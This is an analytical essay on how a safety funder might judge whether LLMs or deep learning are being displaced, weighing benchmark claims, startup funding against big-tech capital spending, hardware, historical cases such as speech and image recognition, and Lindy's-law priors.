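| | Standard harness | Retained reasoning and compressed history | Gain from software |
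|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 23% (estimate) | 16 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37 points |
| Gain from newer model | 55 points | 77 points | |

In both columns, the newer model adds more than the better software does. The newer model also benefits more from the software, so there is no single correct way to divide the improvement between them. The 37-point gain is not evidence for hybrids, because both features only help the network use its own earlier work and do not solve any part of a game.

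Software written for a particular test is even less trustworthy. Before launch, the benchmark's designers had researchers build harnesses using three public games. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, says Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 percent with its harness, more than three times the official score. That result needs to be confirmed by an official run on hidden games before anyone relies on it.

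ARC Prize's own results deserve more trust because its verification programme certifies scores on hidden data. However, five frontier AI labs sponsor ARC-AGI-3, and the independent academic panel reviews the method without checking every result.

### Whether coding agents have already changed the paradigm

In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Gary Marcus argues that "The paradigm has changed" because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is better due to its neurosymbolic design, not scaling. At the centre of its leaked source code, he found a 3,167-line file of classical symbolic AI, much of it one large if-then structure with 486 branch points.

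Marcus is right to call an LLM that runs code a hybrid system. But a reader replied that developers had surrounded generative AI with symbolic code almost from the beginning, citing the simple text matching OpenAI used to filter GPT-3's output. If adding such a filter counts as a change of paradigm, the change happened before ChatGPT.

The better objection is that the network still supplies the general ability. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, for example, it built new tools for each game. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program for navigation, then added others for combat and moving patrols, and wrote a script to check its predictions against what happened. Symbolic search found the route, but the network had worked out the rules and written the search code. A different game would require new symbolic code but not a new network.

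Marcus could fairly answer that a part can be essential without being general, since an agent would be much less reliable without tools. The removal test may therefore find both parts essential. It then helps to ask what people would have to rebuild by hand to move the system into an unfamiliar domain. If the network can rebuild the symbolic part itself, research on the network keeps most of its value.

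### Two leads with opposite histories

Hybrid systems had their most impressive lead in competition mathematics. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. AlphaProof's network proposed steps of a proof and Lean accepted or rejected them, while AlphaGeometry 2 paired a language model with a symbolic engine for geometric deduction. The systems did not work under the same conditions as the contestants, because people first translated the problems into formal language and the systems took up to three days on some of them.

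The hybrids' lead lasted about a year. At the next olympiad, LLMs from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reached gold-medal level by solving five of the six problems in ordinary language within the time limit. The olympiad's coordinators marked Google's answers, while OpenAI had former medallists mark its model's. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Google DeepMind agent powered by Gemini 3 Deep Think has since solved six of ten research problems, according to the majority view of experts, who disagreed about one of the six.

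By contrast, the best method for predicting from tables, such as customer records or medical measurements, was for years usually gradient-boosted trees, which contain no neural network. This method fits many small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Independent teams confirmed its advantage many times on ordinary hardware, and the advantage lasted through several generations of neural networks. Recently, however, pre-trained transformers have overtaken trees on many small tables.

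Boosted trees pass every check except the one on the number of domains. They can't write text, interpret images or plan, so their success gave nobody a reason to stop using deep learning for those tasks. A lead can evidently be real, last a long time and require little compute, yet not affect how developers build the most capable AI.

### Testing a 2026 claim

Logical Intelligence made one of the clearest recent claims for an alternative to LLMs. Its model, Kona, is energy-based, meaning that it gives each candidate solution a score, called its energy, which is low when the solution satisfies all the constraints. Kona proposes a whole sudoku grid, finds which constraints the grid breaks, and revises those parts. The company's *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026) reports that Kona solved 96.2 percent of hard puzzles, in about a third of a second each, while a group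 of LLMs including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 together solved 2 percent. Kona's nearly 13,000 solutions cost about $4 in computing time, and the LLM attempts cost around $11,000.

Kona fails early in the checks as a challenger to deep learning. It learns its energy function and uses gradients to improve its answers in a continuous space, so it is almost certainly a neural network. It could replace LLMs, but the field would still be using deep learning.

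The second check is whether Kona's advantage comes from its energy function. *Small Models Solve Hard Puzzles* describes the Tiny Recursive Model, a small network that also does well at sudoku by repeatedly refining its answer. The advantage may instead come from revising a whole grid or from training on the puzzle, neither of which requires Kona's design. Finding out would require training both models on the same puzzles with the same amount of computation.

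The biggest problem with the comparison is that Logical Intelligence turned off code execution for every model. Its demonstration page explains that the LLMs would otherwise run a brute-force search in Python, which the company considers cheating. The restriction makes sense for testing what an LLM can do unaided, but a customer with a sudoku to solve would let the model write the program, and any funder comparing complete systems should too. Allowing code would also remove most of Kona's cost advantage, because a conventional sudoku program costs almost nothing to run.

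The company ran the test itself, in one domain, against models that have since had several successors. Rerunning it with current LLMs, with and without code, would be an inexpensive way to complete the check.

Logical Intelligence's second headline result is that its system Aleph produced formal proofs for 668 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from a university mathematics contest. The press release for an earlier Aleph score promoted models that don't use language. Yet in the 668-problem run, according to the company, GPT-5.2 planned the proofs, wrote them and refined the plans, while Lean checked the results. Another team has in effect tested whether LLMs can solve such problems without Aleph's software. *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025* (Liu, 2026) describes an agent built on Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2, without specialised training, that solved all 12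 problems of the 2025 contest. Aleph's result is therefore better evidence for LLMs with a proof checker than for energy-based models. Logical Intelligence also plans to keep using LLMs. Its *Energy-Based Models for Reasoning, LLMs for the Interface* (2026) assigns them coordination and translation to and from ordinary language.

Other recent claims fail at different points. AIX's Seed IQ, which uses free-energy methods instead of training, finished all 20 levels of three ARC-AGI-3 games and scored 95 percent after the games became harder. But all three games were public, and the benchmark's designers released a program that scores 100 percent on the public games by replaying human moves. Testing the claim would require running Seed IQ on the hidden games.

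AXIOM, from the company VERSES, is more interesting because it contains no conventional neural network and doesn't use backpropagation, the usual way of calculating gradients. GuruFocus' *VERSES® Digital Brain Beats Google's Top AI At “Gameworld 10k” Atari Challenge* says an outside firm, Soothsayer Analytics, confirmed AXIOM's advantage. AXIOM has only shown this advantage on simple games.

Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* cites a hybrid robot system that succeeded 95 percent of the time on a task with three blocks, against 34 percent for the better of two neural models, and used about a hundredth of the energy. On an unseen version with four blocks, the hybrid succeeded 78 percent of the time and the neural models never did. The four-block result makes this stronger evidence than a single high score, but a neural model that can call the same kind of planner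 as the hybrid would be a fairer comparison.

Claims that deep learning has reached a limit in principle need the same checking. *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning* (Dong, Jamnik and Liò, 2026) starts from a system that reasons perfectly about syllogisms without training data. Even if networks trained on data can never match that system unaided, an LLM could call a logic program that matches it.

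### What each grade of result warrants

The six checks lead to a grade. The requirement of three domains is a judgement, and a funder could reasonably ask for more.

| Grade | What the checks have established | What it warrants | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No relevant lead | The lead disappears under equal conditions, or an LLM does the work | Record it and move on | Aleph as a rival to LLMs |
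| 1. Narrow lead | A fair test in one domain, not yet repeated | Retest after the next two record-setting models | AXIOM, provisionally |
| 2. Lasting narrow lead | Independent tests in one domain, and a lead that survives two releases | Safety work on the system's actual uses, with no wider change | Gradient-boosted trees |
| 3. Broad parity | Outsiders find that it matches the best models in three unrelated domains, on hidden tests | Pay for replication; try existing safety methods on it | None of these systems |
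| 4. Broad, cheaper superiority | Two independent teams reproduce a lead in most domains, at lower cost, and it survives two releases | Start moving research that would lose its value | None of these systems |

Early spending makes the most sense at grade 3. Trying current monitoring and interpretability methods on a promising system costs little, and it lets researchers measure how well the methods transfer instead of guessing.

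Each grade also needs to be paired with a level from the evolutionary tree. If Kona reached grade 4, it would mainly threaten the monitoring of written reasoning, about 12 percent of the example portfolio, because it reasons in vectors instead of words. If AXIOM reached grade 4, it would threaten training-based work and probably interpretability too, for a loss closer to 89 percent. A grade 3 result for AXIOM would therefore deserve more of a funder's attention than a grade 4 result for Kona.

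## Reading shifts in investment, staff and hardware

Outsiders can check a rival system only after its developer publishes a result, but investors sometimes see the research earlier. In July 2026 Nvidia invested several billion dollars in Safe Superintelligence (SSI), the company Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI. Nvidia had first been given a rare look at SSI's unpublished work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). A funder won't get that access, but can track which methods attract money, senior researchers and chip orders.

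Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $1 billion on capital projects every eleven hours in the third quarter of 2026, so a first funding round of that size does not necessarily mark a turning point.

### Building the ratio

The basic indicator is a fraction, calculated separately for each level of the paradigm:

share = money raised in a year by companies betting against that level ÷ spending on the present paradigm in the same year

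A company that pursues an alternative to deep learning also pursues an alternative to LLMs, so the money it raises counts at both levels. Only money raised during the year counts, because valuations and lifetime totals would inflate the result.

The denominator is the total capital spending that the same four firms plan for 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts this at $720–740 billion as of the end of October, up from at least $640 billion in January. The calculations below use the midpoint, $730 billion.

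The numerator takes more judgement. LeCun's AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March (Financial Express, *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*). In April, Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion (CNA, *UK-based AI startup Ineffable raises $1.1 billion in Europe's largest seed financing*). Its founder, David Silver, worked on AlphaGo and AlphaZero and wants a system that learns from its own experience without human data. Observer's *Yann LeCun’s Paris A.I. Startup AMI Labs Raises Record $1B Seed Round* (2026) lists two more world-model companies, Fei-Fei Li's World Labs and General Intuition. The simulation company Odyssey raised €267 million from investors including Amazon (The Irish Times, *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world*, 2026).

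| Company | Latest known round | What it is building | Level it bets against |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion, March 2026 | World models for planning | LLM |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion, April 2026 | RL without human data | LLM |
| World Labs | $1 billion, February 2026 | Models that generate 3D worlds | LLM, doubtfully |
| Odyssey | About $0.3 billion, June 2026 | Simulations of the physical world | LLM, doubtfully |
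| General Intuition | $0.13 billion, October 2025 | World models | LLM, doubtfully |
| SSI | About $5 billion (reported), July 2026 | Undisclosed | Unknown |
| Ndea | No published sum | Program synthesis guided by deep learning | None, since it keeps deep learning |

Three of the entries are doubtful because a world model need not compete with an LLM. In an essay described by AP, Li divides world models into renderers, which make convincing scenes; simulators, which reproduce physical structure; and planners, which work out what an agent should do. Planners are the most likely to rival LLMs as a route to general intelligence. Renderers are the most commercially viable today, and a company can sell one to film studios without taking a view on what LLMs will achieve.

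SSI is harder to classify. The companies have not disclosed the size of Nvidia's investment, and the $5 billion figure comes from press reports. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) describes SSI's project, partly from rumour, as a language model whose weights change while it reads. If so, SSI is still building on LLMs, but its model would undermine safety work that assumes training ends before release. A funder should therefore record both the level and which of the six conditions in the audit each company threatens.

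| What counts | Raised in 2026 | Share of $730 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Not an LLM: AMI Labs and Ineffable only | $2.1 billion | 0.29% |
| Not an LLM: World Labs and Odyssey as well | $3.4 billion | 0.47% |
| The same, with SSI | $8.4 billion | 1.2% |
| Not deep learning | No large confirmed round | Close to 0% |

The last row cannot be exactly zero, because companies such as VERSES and AIX spend money on non-neural methods. But they would have needed to raise $730 million in the year to reach 0.1 percent.

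Investment in alternatives to LLMs is rising relative to the four large firms' capital spending. In 2024, World Labs raised $230 million, equal to 0.09 percent of the roughly $250 billion those firms spent, by Fitzgerald's figures. The 2026 share is 0.47 percent, about five times as high. But three funding rounds account for nearly all of the 2026 investment, and the list of 2024 deals is probably incomplete, so a funder should use two-year totals and not read much into one deal.

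### Problems with the denominator

Capital spending is easy to find but a poor measure of spending on LLMs. It includes warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and the cost of serving customers. Amazon's cloud division accounted for only about 65 percent of the company's capital spending in the third quarter. The data centres could also train world models, so building them does not commit a company to text prediction.

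The share is much larger when start-ups are compared only with other start-ups. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by The Economist of 29 "neolabs", independent research companies that together raised $23 billion over two years. Even if The Economist counted all five world-model and RL companies in the table, they would account for only about a sixth of that money. The neolab label is also weak evidence about a company's method, since Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion as a neolab and its product helps customers fine-tune existing kinds of model.

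Broad categories can mislead even more. According to CB Insights figures reported third-hand in News Anyway's *Fei-Fei Li Reveals World Labs 'Tiger Mom' Style as Startup Scales Fast* (2026), funding for "physical AI" was $6.9 billion in 2025, about five times the $1.4 billion in 2024. That category can include robot companies that use transformers, so its growth doesn't necessarily mean investment is moving away from deep learning.

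The share is under half a percent or about 16 percent, depending on the denominator. Neither is the right answer, but a funder can still follow the trend by using the same denominator each time.

The ratio also excludes what large companies spend on alternatives internally. Google plans to spend about $200 billion in 2026. If 2 percent of that went to its own world models, the total would be about $4 billion, more than the $3.4 billion raised by the four start-ups.

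### People, papers and public money

Several well-known researchers have left frontier companies to work on something else. LeCun left Meta in November 2025, and AMI Labs' leadership includes other former Meta staff. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* also names David Silver, who left Google DeepMind, and Jerry Tworek, who helped build OpenAI's reasoning models and started Core Automation to work on continuous learning. In September 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Ineffable had hired from DeepMind, the AI company InstaDeep and a venture firm.

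People also move the other way. Daniel Gross, SSI's chief executive, left for Meta in 2025. A departure can have several causes. LeCun left Meta as it reorganised its AI work under Alexandr Wang, whom he called inexperienced.

Tracking a fixed list of, say, 200 senior researchers at frontier companies is better than listing famous departures, because it shows what share have left. Every six months, the count would be the number who have left to work on a different paradigm, minus those who have come back. Five net departures would be 2.5 percent. A company reassigning a whole team is stronger evidence than a resignation, because its managers are giving up the team's other work.

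Tracking research papers also requires a fixed sample. A funder could draw 400 papers at random from the same few conferences each year and have somebody classify the method in each. If 5 percent of all papers used non-neural methods, the share in the sample would usually fall between 3 and 7 percent. A rise to 6 percent would be too small to detect, but a rise to 10 percent would probably be visible. Searching for keywords takes less work but is unreliable, since "neurosymbolic" can describe an ordinary chatbot. Papers also leave out private work. SSI has released no notable research, and only slightly more than half of the neolabs in The Economist's count had published code.

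Public programmes have so far followed private investors. The British Business Bank put $20 million into Ineffable, under 2 percent of the round, and the UK's Sovereign AI initiative also took part. Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, backed AMI Labs. The British government said it aimed to strengthen domestic AI, which is a reason to invest in a London company whatever its method. It would be better evidence of a change in expert opinion if a public agency reserved part of its research budget for non-neural methods and opened it to any applicant.

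### The hardware lottery

In her 2020 essay "The Hardware Lottery", the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Neural networks were once at a disadvantage for this reason. She cites a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two such cores and four graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed for video games.

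GPUs suit neural networks because most of a network's work is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations but involves only 3n² numbers, counting the result, so the chip performs about 2n/3 operations for each number it handles, or about 2,700 when n = 4,096. This lets thousands of small calculating units work at once without waiting for data. A program that searches a branching tree of possibilities may need new data at every step and can't choose the next step until it has finished the last, so most of the chip sits idle.

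An algorithm that needs fewer operations can still take longer on hardware suited to neural networks. Suppose a symbolic method needs a tenth as many operations as a neural network, but a GPU runs those operations at a fiftieth of the speed. The symbolic method will take five times as long, and researchers who compare running times will conclude that it is worse.

The new companies are using the same hardware as other AI developers. Ineffable, described as an "anti-LLM" developer in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026), will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs. SSI had been using TPUs, Google's own AI chips, before its Nvidia deal, according to *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (Exame, 2026). World Labs had already adapted its models to AMD's GPUs when it announced in September that it had agreed to join AMD (World Labs, 2026).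 These choices fit the classification above, in which investors are betting against LLMs but not against deep learning. They don't prove it, because a small company has to rent whatever hardware is available.

Nvidia also invested in AMI Labs, Ineffable and World Labs. It sells chips to both LLM developers and their challengers, so its investments are weak evidence about which method it expects to win. According to Globes, SSI will probably return Nvidia's money by buying its GPUs.

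Existing contracts slow any change in hardware. At the end of September 2026, Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. Its servers typically last six years. Even if its engineers decided that a non-neural method was better, Google would keep receiving conventional hardware for some time.

That is why a large order for different chips would be informative. The buyer would be giving up mature software and a large supply of existing machines. To be strong evidence, the order would have to come from a company that could easily have bought GPUs, and the chips would have to be good at something other than matrix multiplication. Many new AI chips just run transformers more cheaply, which would entrench the present paradigm. AP mentions Extropic, a start-up building specialised chips suited to world models, but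 a start-up designing a chip is only weak evidence.

### Other reasons for money to move

Investors follow fashion. AMI Labs' own chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted in March 2026 that within six months "every company will call itself a world model to raise funding."

Investors also back people, so a large funding round may reflect confidence in the founder more than in the method. SpAItial, another world-model start-up, raised $13 million in its first round, about an eightieth of what AMI Labs raised. Sonya Huang of Sequoia, one of Ineffable's investors, justified the investment by saying that fewer than a handful of people had done truly foundational work and that Silver was one of them (City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*). If lesser-known teams using the same method began to raise similar sums, the method would be a more plausible explanation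 than the founder.

A venture investor doesn't need to think a method will probably work, either. Investors valued Ineffable at $5.1 billion, and thezvi's *AI #193* reports a valuation of $1.25 trillion for OpenAI. If success would make Ineffable worth as much as OpenAI, an investor breaks even on average with a 0.4 percent chance of success (5.1/1,250). If later rounds halve the investor's stake and the investor wants an expected return of three times the money, the required chance is still only about 2.4 percent. Investors could therefore fund a billion-dollar round while thinking the company will almost certainly fail to replace LLMs.

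Spending on the present paradigm can fall for reasons unrelated to its merits. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, and that cut was bigger than all the non-LLM funding rounds of 2026, excluding SSI's. Profits and interest rates matter more. The four firms' free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, fell 70 percent in a year to $62 billion. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that the four firms and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and cites a Bank of America estimate that capital spending could reach $1,163 billion in 2027. Firms that borrow this much might have to cut back if lenders wanted higher rates, even if their models were improving as fast as ever.

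If capital spending halved and the start-ups raised the same $3.4 billion, their share would double to 0.94 percent even though investors had put no more money into alternatives. Capital spending and start-up funding should therefore be plotted separately. If investors were cutting back generally, both would probably fall. If they were moving money from LLMs to a better method, start-up funding would rise as capital spending fell.

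Byrnes gives a reason to doubt that low investment means no successor is coming. He argues that a successor will attract little investment until it can do things LLMs can't, and that by then little research may remain to be done. We would expect the near-zero share for methods outside deep learning if he is right, but also if no such method works, so it shouldn't reassure anyone that no successor is coming.

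### What to ask the frontier laboratories

The most informative figure would be the share of a frontier laboratory's computation that goes to another method. The laboratory's researchers can compare the method directly with their best LLMs, using results that no outside investor sees. They also give up LLM capacity to pursue it, because a chip that is training a world model can't train or run an LLM at the same time.

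At the start of 2025, Google DeepMind announced plans for large models that simulate the world, as Transformer notes. Unless such an announcement gives the share of computation involved, it could describe a major change of direction or a small team. Every six months, a funder could ask each laboratory what percentage of its research and training computation went to models other than LLMs, and what percentage went to systems that do not learn by gradient descent. It should also ask what the models are for. World models that generate video games or training scenes for robots may be a new product line, whereas a world model that takes over planning from the company's main LLM would change how the company builds its most capable AI.

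Laboratories may refuse to answer, and outsiders would struggle to verify any answers. Even so, a rise from 2 to 10 percent within a year, at a laboratory whose total computation was still growing, would be hard to attribute to a chip shortage, a bad bond market or one founder's reputation.

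## Weighing the signals against past cases

Slower scaling, scarce data, a rival at the frontier and shifting investment can all appear without a change of paradigm. How much each signal should change a funder's opinion depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the signal if the paradigm is being replaced divided by its probability if the paradigm is not. A ratio of 1 means the signal carries no information. History is the natural source for estimating these ratios, but AI has had only a handful of real displacements and about as many well-known false alarms.

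### Four methods that lost their lead

Expert systems, the if-then programs of the 1970s and 1980s, declined before there was a better general method to replace them. The computer maker DEC used one called XCON to configure customers' orders. It saved the company money, but engineers had to keep rewriting its thousands of rules as the products changed. In 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran such programs collapsed, and funding for the field shrank. Rising upkeep costs and falling investment were visible for years, but statistical learning took over only gradually in the 1990s, and deep learning came later still. A funder who left expert systems in 1987 would not have known what to fund instead.

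Speech recognition changed much faster. For about 25 years, recognisers had used Gaussian mixtures, a statistical method for matching short slices of sound to the sounds of a language. By the 2000s, progress on recorded phone conversations had slowed. In 2009 Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto used a deep network to beat the published results on a small benchmark. In 2011 Microsoft researchers cut the share of wrong words on a phone-call test from 27.4 to 18.5 percent, and by 2012 Google was using deep networks in Android's voice search. The networks replaced only the Gaussian mixtures in the recogniser.

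In image recognition, methods based on hand-designed features lost their lead in a single contest. The annual ImageNet challenge gave every team about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories and allowed each program five guesses per test image. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists the winners' error rates as 28.2 percent in 2010 and 16.4 percent in 2012, when AlexNet won. The 2011 winner, which used hand-designed features, had an error rate of about 26 percent, and so did the 2012 runner-up. The older approach had stalled, but nobody could have known that before AlexNet's result came out. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' own history, calls 2012 a turning point but also notes that methods based on Fisher vectors, the runner-up's way of summarising hand-designed features, kept performing strongly through 2014.

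Other teams followed AlexNet almost at once, and most entrants in 2013 used deep convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors across the whole image. The winning entry's error rate fell to 6.7 percent in 2014 and to 3.57 percent in 2015, below the roughly 5 percent of a trained person. The only clear warning before AlexNet came in 2011, when a convolutional network from a Swiss laboratory beat people at the narrow task of recognising traffic signs.

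In machine translation, researchers had about two years' warning that neural networks would replace the leading method. The leading systems at the time combined phrases whose translations they had counted in large collections of bilingual text. In 2014 a Google team that included Sutskever trained a neural network that beat a standard phrase-based system at translating English into French, though not the best one. By 2016 neural systems were winning most of the language pairs they entered in the field's main annual contest, and Google began switching its public translation service to neural networks that autumn.

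| Old method | What outsiders could see beforehand | From that warning to the loss of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | Rising upkeep costs, then falling investment | Several years, with no direct successor |
| Gaussian mixtures for speech | Slower progress; a rival's win on a small benchmark | 2 to 3 years |
| Hand-designed image features | A rival's win on a narrow task | About 1 year |
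| Phrase-based translation | A rival close to the best systems | About 2 years |

In all three cases where a new method replaced the old one, the earliest useful warning was a good result from the new method. Progress had visibly slowed beforehand in speech recognition but not in image recognition. Investment came late, with Google buying Hinton's small company in March 2013, five months after AlexNet's win. None of the three changes followed a shortage of data. If anything, data had become more plentiful, and deep networks won partly because they made better use of the new large datasets.

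These cases also show a weakness in the grades for hybrid results, which require parity in three unrelated domains before a funder pays for replication. Deep learning would have met that standard only in 2014, after speech, images and translation, but somebody responsible for the safety of image recognisers would have needed to move in 2012. The three-domain rule suits a funder concerned with general-purpose AI, while anyone working on a single application should act on a lead in that application alone.

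The table is also a biased sample, because it contains only methods that were displaced. Researchers often announce a win on a small benchmark, and most of these wins don't lead to wider success. A fair estimate of the likelihood ratio would have to count those failures too, and nobody has counted them.

### When deep learning only seemed to stall

Gary Marcus has made the best-known predictions of trouble for deep learning. In January 2018, his paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* listed ten limits of the method, including its need for large amounts of data and its poor grasp of cause and effect, and suggested that it might be approaching a wall. The paper opened with a remark by François Chollet, who later created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, that returns in vision and speech had started to diminish in 2016 and 2017. The remark was accurate about those fields. The ImageNet organisers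 retired their classification contest in 2017, when the winning error was down to 2.25 percent. But progress had moved to language. The transformer had also appeared in 2017, and OpenAI released its first GPT model five months after Marcus's paper.

Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022. He argued that the scaling laws were only observed regularities that might not hold, and that they measured prediction rather than comprehension. ChatGPT came out that November and GPT-4 the following March. Marcus can fairly reply that he was asking for hybrid systems and reliable reasoning, and that chatbots still make things up. His article has held up reasonably well as a complaint about reliability, but it would have been a poor reason to move research away from deep learning in 2022.

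In November 2024 several news organisations reported that new models had disappointed their developers. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson collected the evidence: OpenAI's unreleased Orion was not much better at programming than GPT-4, Google was seeing only gradual gains in Gemini, and Anthropic was late with an expected Claude model. Sutskever had told Reuters that the age of scaling was over. Olson expected AI to follow an S-curve rather than collapse, with progress slow at first, then fast, then slow again.

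In the same quarter as those reports, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 produced the largest quarterly gain in Epoch's capability index in the series used for the slowdown test. The reports may well have been right that larger pre-training runs were producing smaller improvements, but developers had already found another way to use computation.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, fits the same explanation. It was OpenAI's largest model, and most of its improvement came from pre-training. It cost far more to run than its predecessors, and smaller reasoning models beat it at mathematics and programming. OpenAI withdrew it from its API that summer. GPT-5 got a worse reception in August 2025, because expectations were higher and OpenAI removed an older model that many users were attached to. Yet the slowdown test never came close to triggering an alarm, and Epoch's record rose every quarter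 through September 2026.

Statistical modelling did no better than journalism. According to *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, another of Alexander's essays, a team from Wharton fitted curves to METR's time horizons in early 2026 and predicted that growth would soon flatten. The next model released did not fit the prediction. The essay compares this with official forecasts of solar power, which predicted year after year that installations would level off, but installations kept growing.

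Most of these warnings were partly right. Image benchmarks were close to saturation in 2018, and pre-training alone probably was giving less in 2024. The mistake was to infer from one ingredient of deep learning that the whole method was finished. It therefore helps to note whether each report of a slowdown concerns one ingredient or the whole method. In late 2024 a funder could reasonably have concluded that future LLMs would depend less on pre-training and more on RL, and moved some people to studying written reasoning, but would have had hardly any reason to prepare for the end of gradient descent.

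### Whether slowing predicts replacement

The S-curve that Olson invoked comes from research on industrial innovation. In the usual version, an old technology matures and its performance levels off, a new one starts out worse, and the two curves cross once. If that pattern were reliable, slower progress would be a strong signal of replacement.

Clayton Christensen tested the idea on the disk-drive industry in two 1992 papers. The first found that some firms got far more out of old components, such as the heads that read and write data, than others did, so the flattening reflected the limits of particular firms rather than of the technology. Christensen also found that a forecast that a technology was maturing could itself stall progress, because firms that believed it stopped trying to improve the technology. Firms that switched early to new components gained no advantage over those that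 persisted with old ones. Similarly, if AI developers came to believe that LLMs had peaked and moved their best researchers elsewhere, LLM progress would slow whether or not they were right.

The second paper, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II* (1992), concerns architecture, meaning how the components fit together. Newcomers had an advantage over established firms in architecture, but not in components. Smaller disk drives, for example, were worse by the measures that existing customers used, and sold first to makers of smaller computers. Speech recognition in 2010 looks like a change of component, and established companies such as Microsoft and Google adopted it quickly. A new training rule that fitted into existing LLMs would probably spread the same way, through the frontier laboratories. A successor with a different architecture might start in robots or cheap devices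 instead, where it would not show up in comparisons with the best LLMs.

Sood and Tellis studied technologies across several industries and found long periods of no progress followed by large jumps. Gas-discharge lighting stagnated for years and fell behind arc discharge, but after almost 20 years it improved sharply and took the lead again. This second crossing contradicts the simple S-curve. A funder who had abandoned gas discharge for good would have been wrong.

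*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012), a larger study, turned this pattern into a forecasting model using data on 25 technologies in six markets, covering 804 technology-years. In the "Step and Wait" model, performance stays flat for a while and then jumps. The model estimates the length of the wait and the size of the jump from features such as a technology's age and number of competitors. It predicted performance better than smooth curves, including the exponential curve of Moore's law and the usual S-curves. The study also found that technologies with many earlier steps tend to have smaller steps and shorter waits.

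If long plateaus are normal in technologies that survive, a plateau is weak evidence of replacement. AI is a partial exception because it has set new records every few months for years, like the technologies with short waits between records. A two-year pause would therefore be more unusual for LLMs than for lamps. But even a permanent plateau may not lead to a successor. In Alexander's example, the airspeed record rose through several generations of engine and then stopped because no government or company had enough reason to pay for more speed.

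The cases above allow a crude estimate of the likelihood ratio. Progress slowed visibly before two of the four displacements, or three if the translation case is read generously (50 to 75 percent). Prominent claims that deep learning was slowing appeared in five of the 14 years from 2013 to 2026 (36 percent). The ratio is therefore between 1.4 and 2.1. A measured slowdown that chip shortages and pauses can't explain deserves more weight than a run of newspaper articles, so 2 is a reasonable working value. With so few cases, the true ratio could easily be 1 or 4.

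### Setting the prior with Lindy's law

A likelihood ratio only says how far to move from a starting point. Alexander gets his starting point from Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that things without a natural lifespan tend to last about as long again as they have lasted already. In its simplest form, a method of age a survives at least t more years with probability a/(a + t). The probability that something supersedes it within t years is therefore

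P = t / (a + t)

Setting P to one quarter gives t = a/3. By Alexander's dates, LLMs are 9 years old in 2026 and deep learning is 16. The formula therefore gives a 25 percent chance of a successor to LLMs within 3 years and a successor to deep learning within 5.3 years, which Alexander rounds to 5.

The result depends on the birthday.

| What is ageing | Age in 2026 | Chance of a successor within five years |
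|---|---|---|
| LLMs, from 2017 | 9 | 36% |
| Deep learning, from AlexNet's win in 2012 | 14 | 26% |
| Deep learning, from 2010 | 16 | 24% |
| Multi-layer networks, from 1967 | 59 | 8% |
| Neural networks, from the perceptron of 1958 | 68 | 7% |

It is unclear which row applies. A funder cares how long a method will stay at the frontier, and neural networks of every kind have led the field only since about 2012. If we count from then, the last two rows should also show 26 percent. Someone who thinks the long survival of neural networks is evidence of their merits will prefer 7 or 8 percent.

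The usual justification for the formula has a more basic flaw. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed the same rule in 1993, reasoning that an observer probably doesn't arrive at a special moment. If the moment is random, there is a 50 percent chance that the thing observed is in the first half of its life, in which case it will last at least as long as it already has. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) shows that this argument holds only while the age is unknown. An observer who knows the age should instead take the distribution of lifetimes for things of that kind, discard the lifetimes shorter than that age, and rescale the rest. This reproduces Gott's rule only if the density of lifetimes T is proportional to 1/T², which describes something with no characteristic timescale.

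Dogs do have a characteristic timescale. Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to his colleagues, six of them over ten years old. For each of those six, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of reaching that age. Gott declined, and Caves later confirmed that he would have won all six bets.

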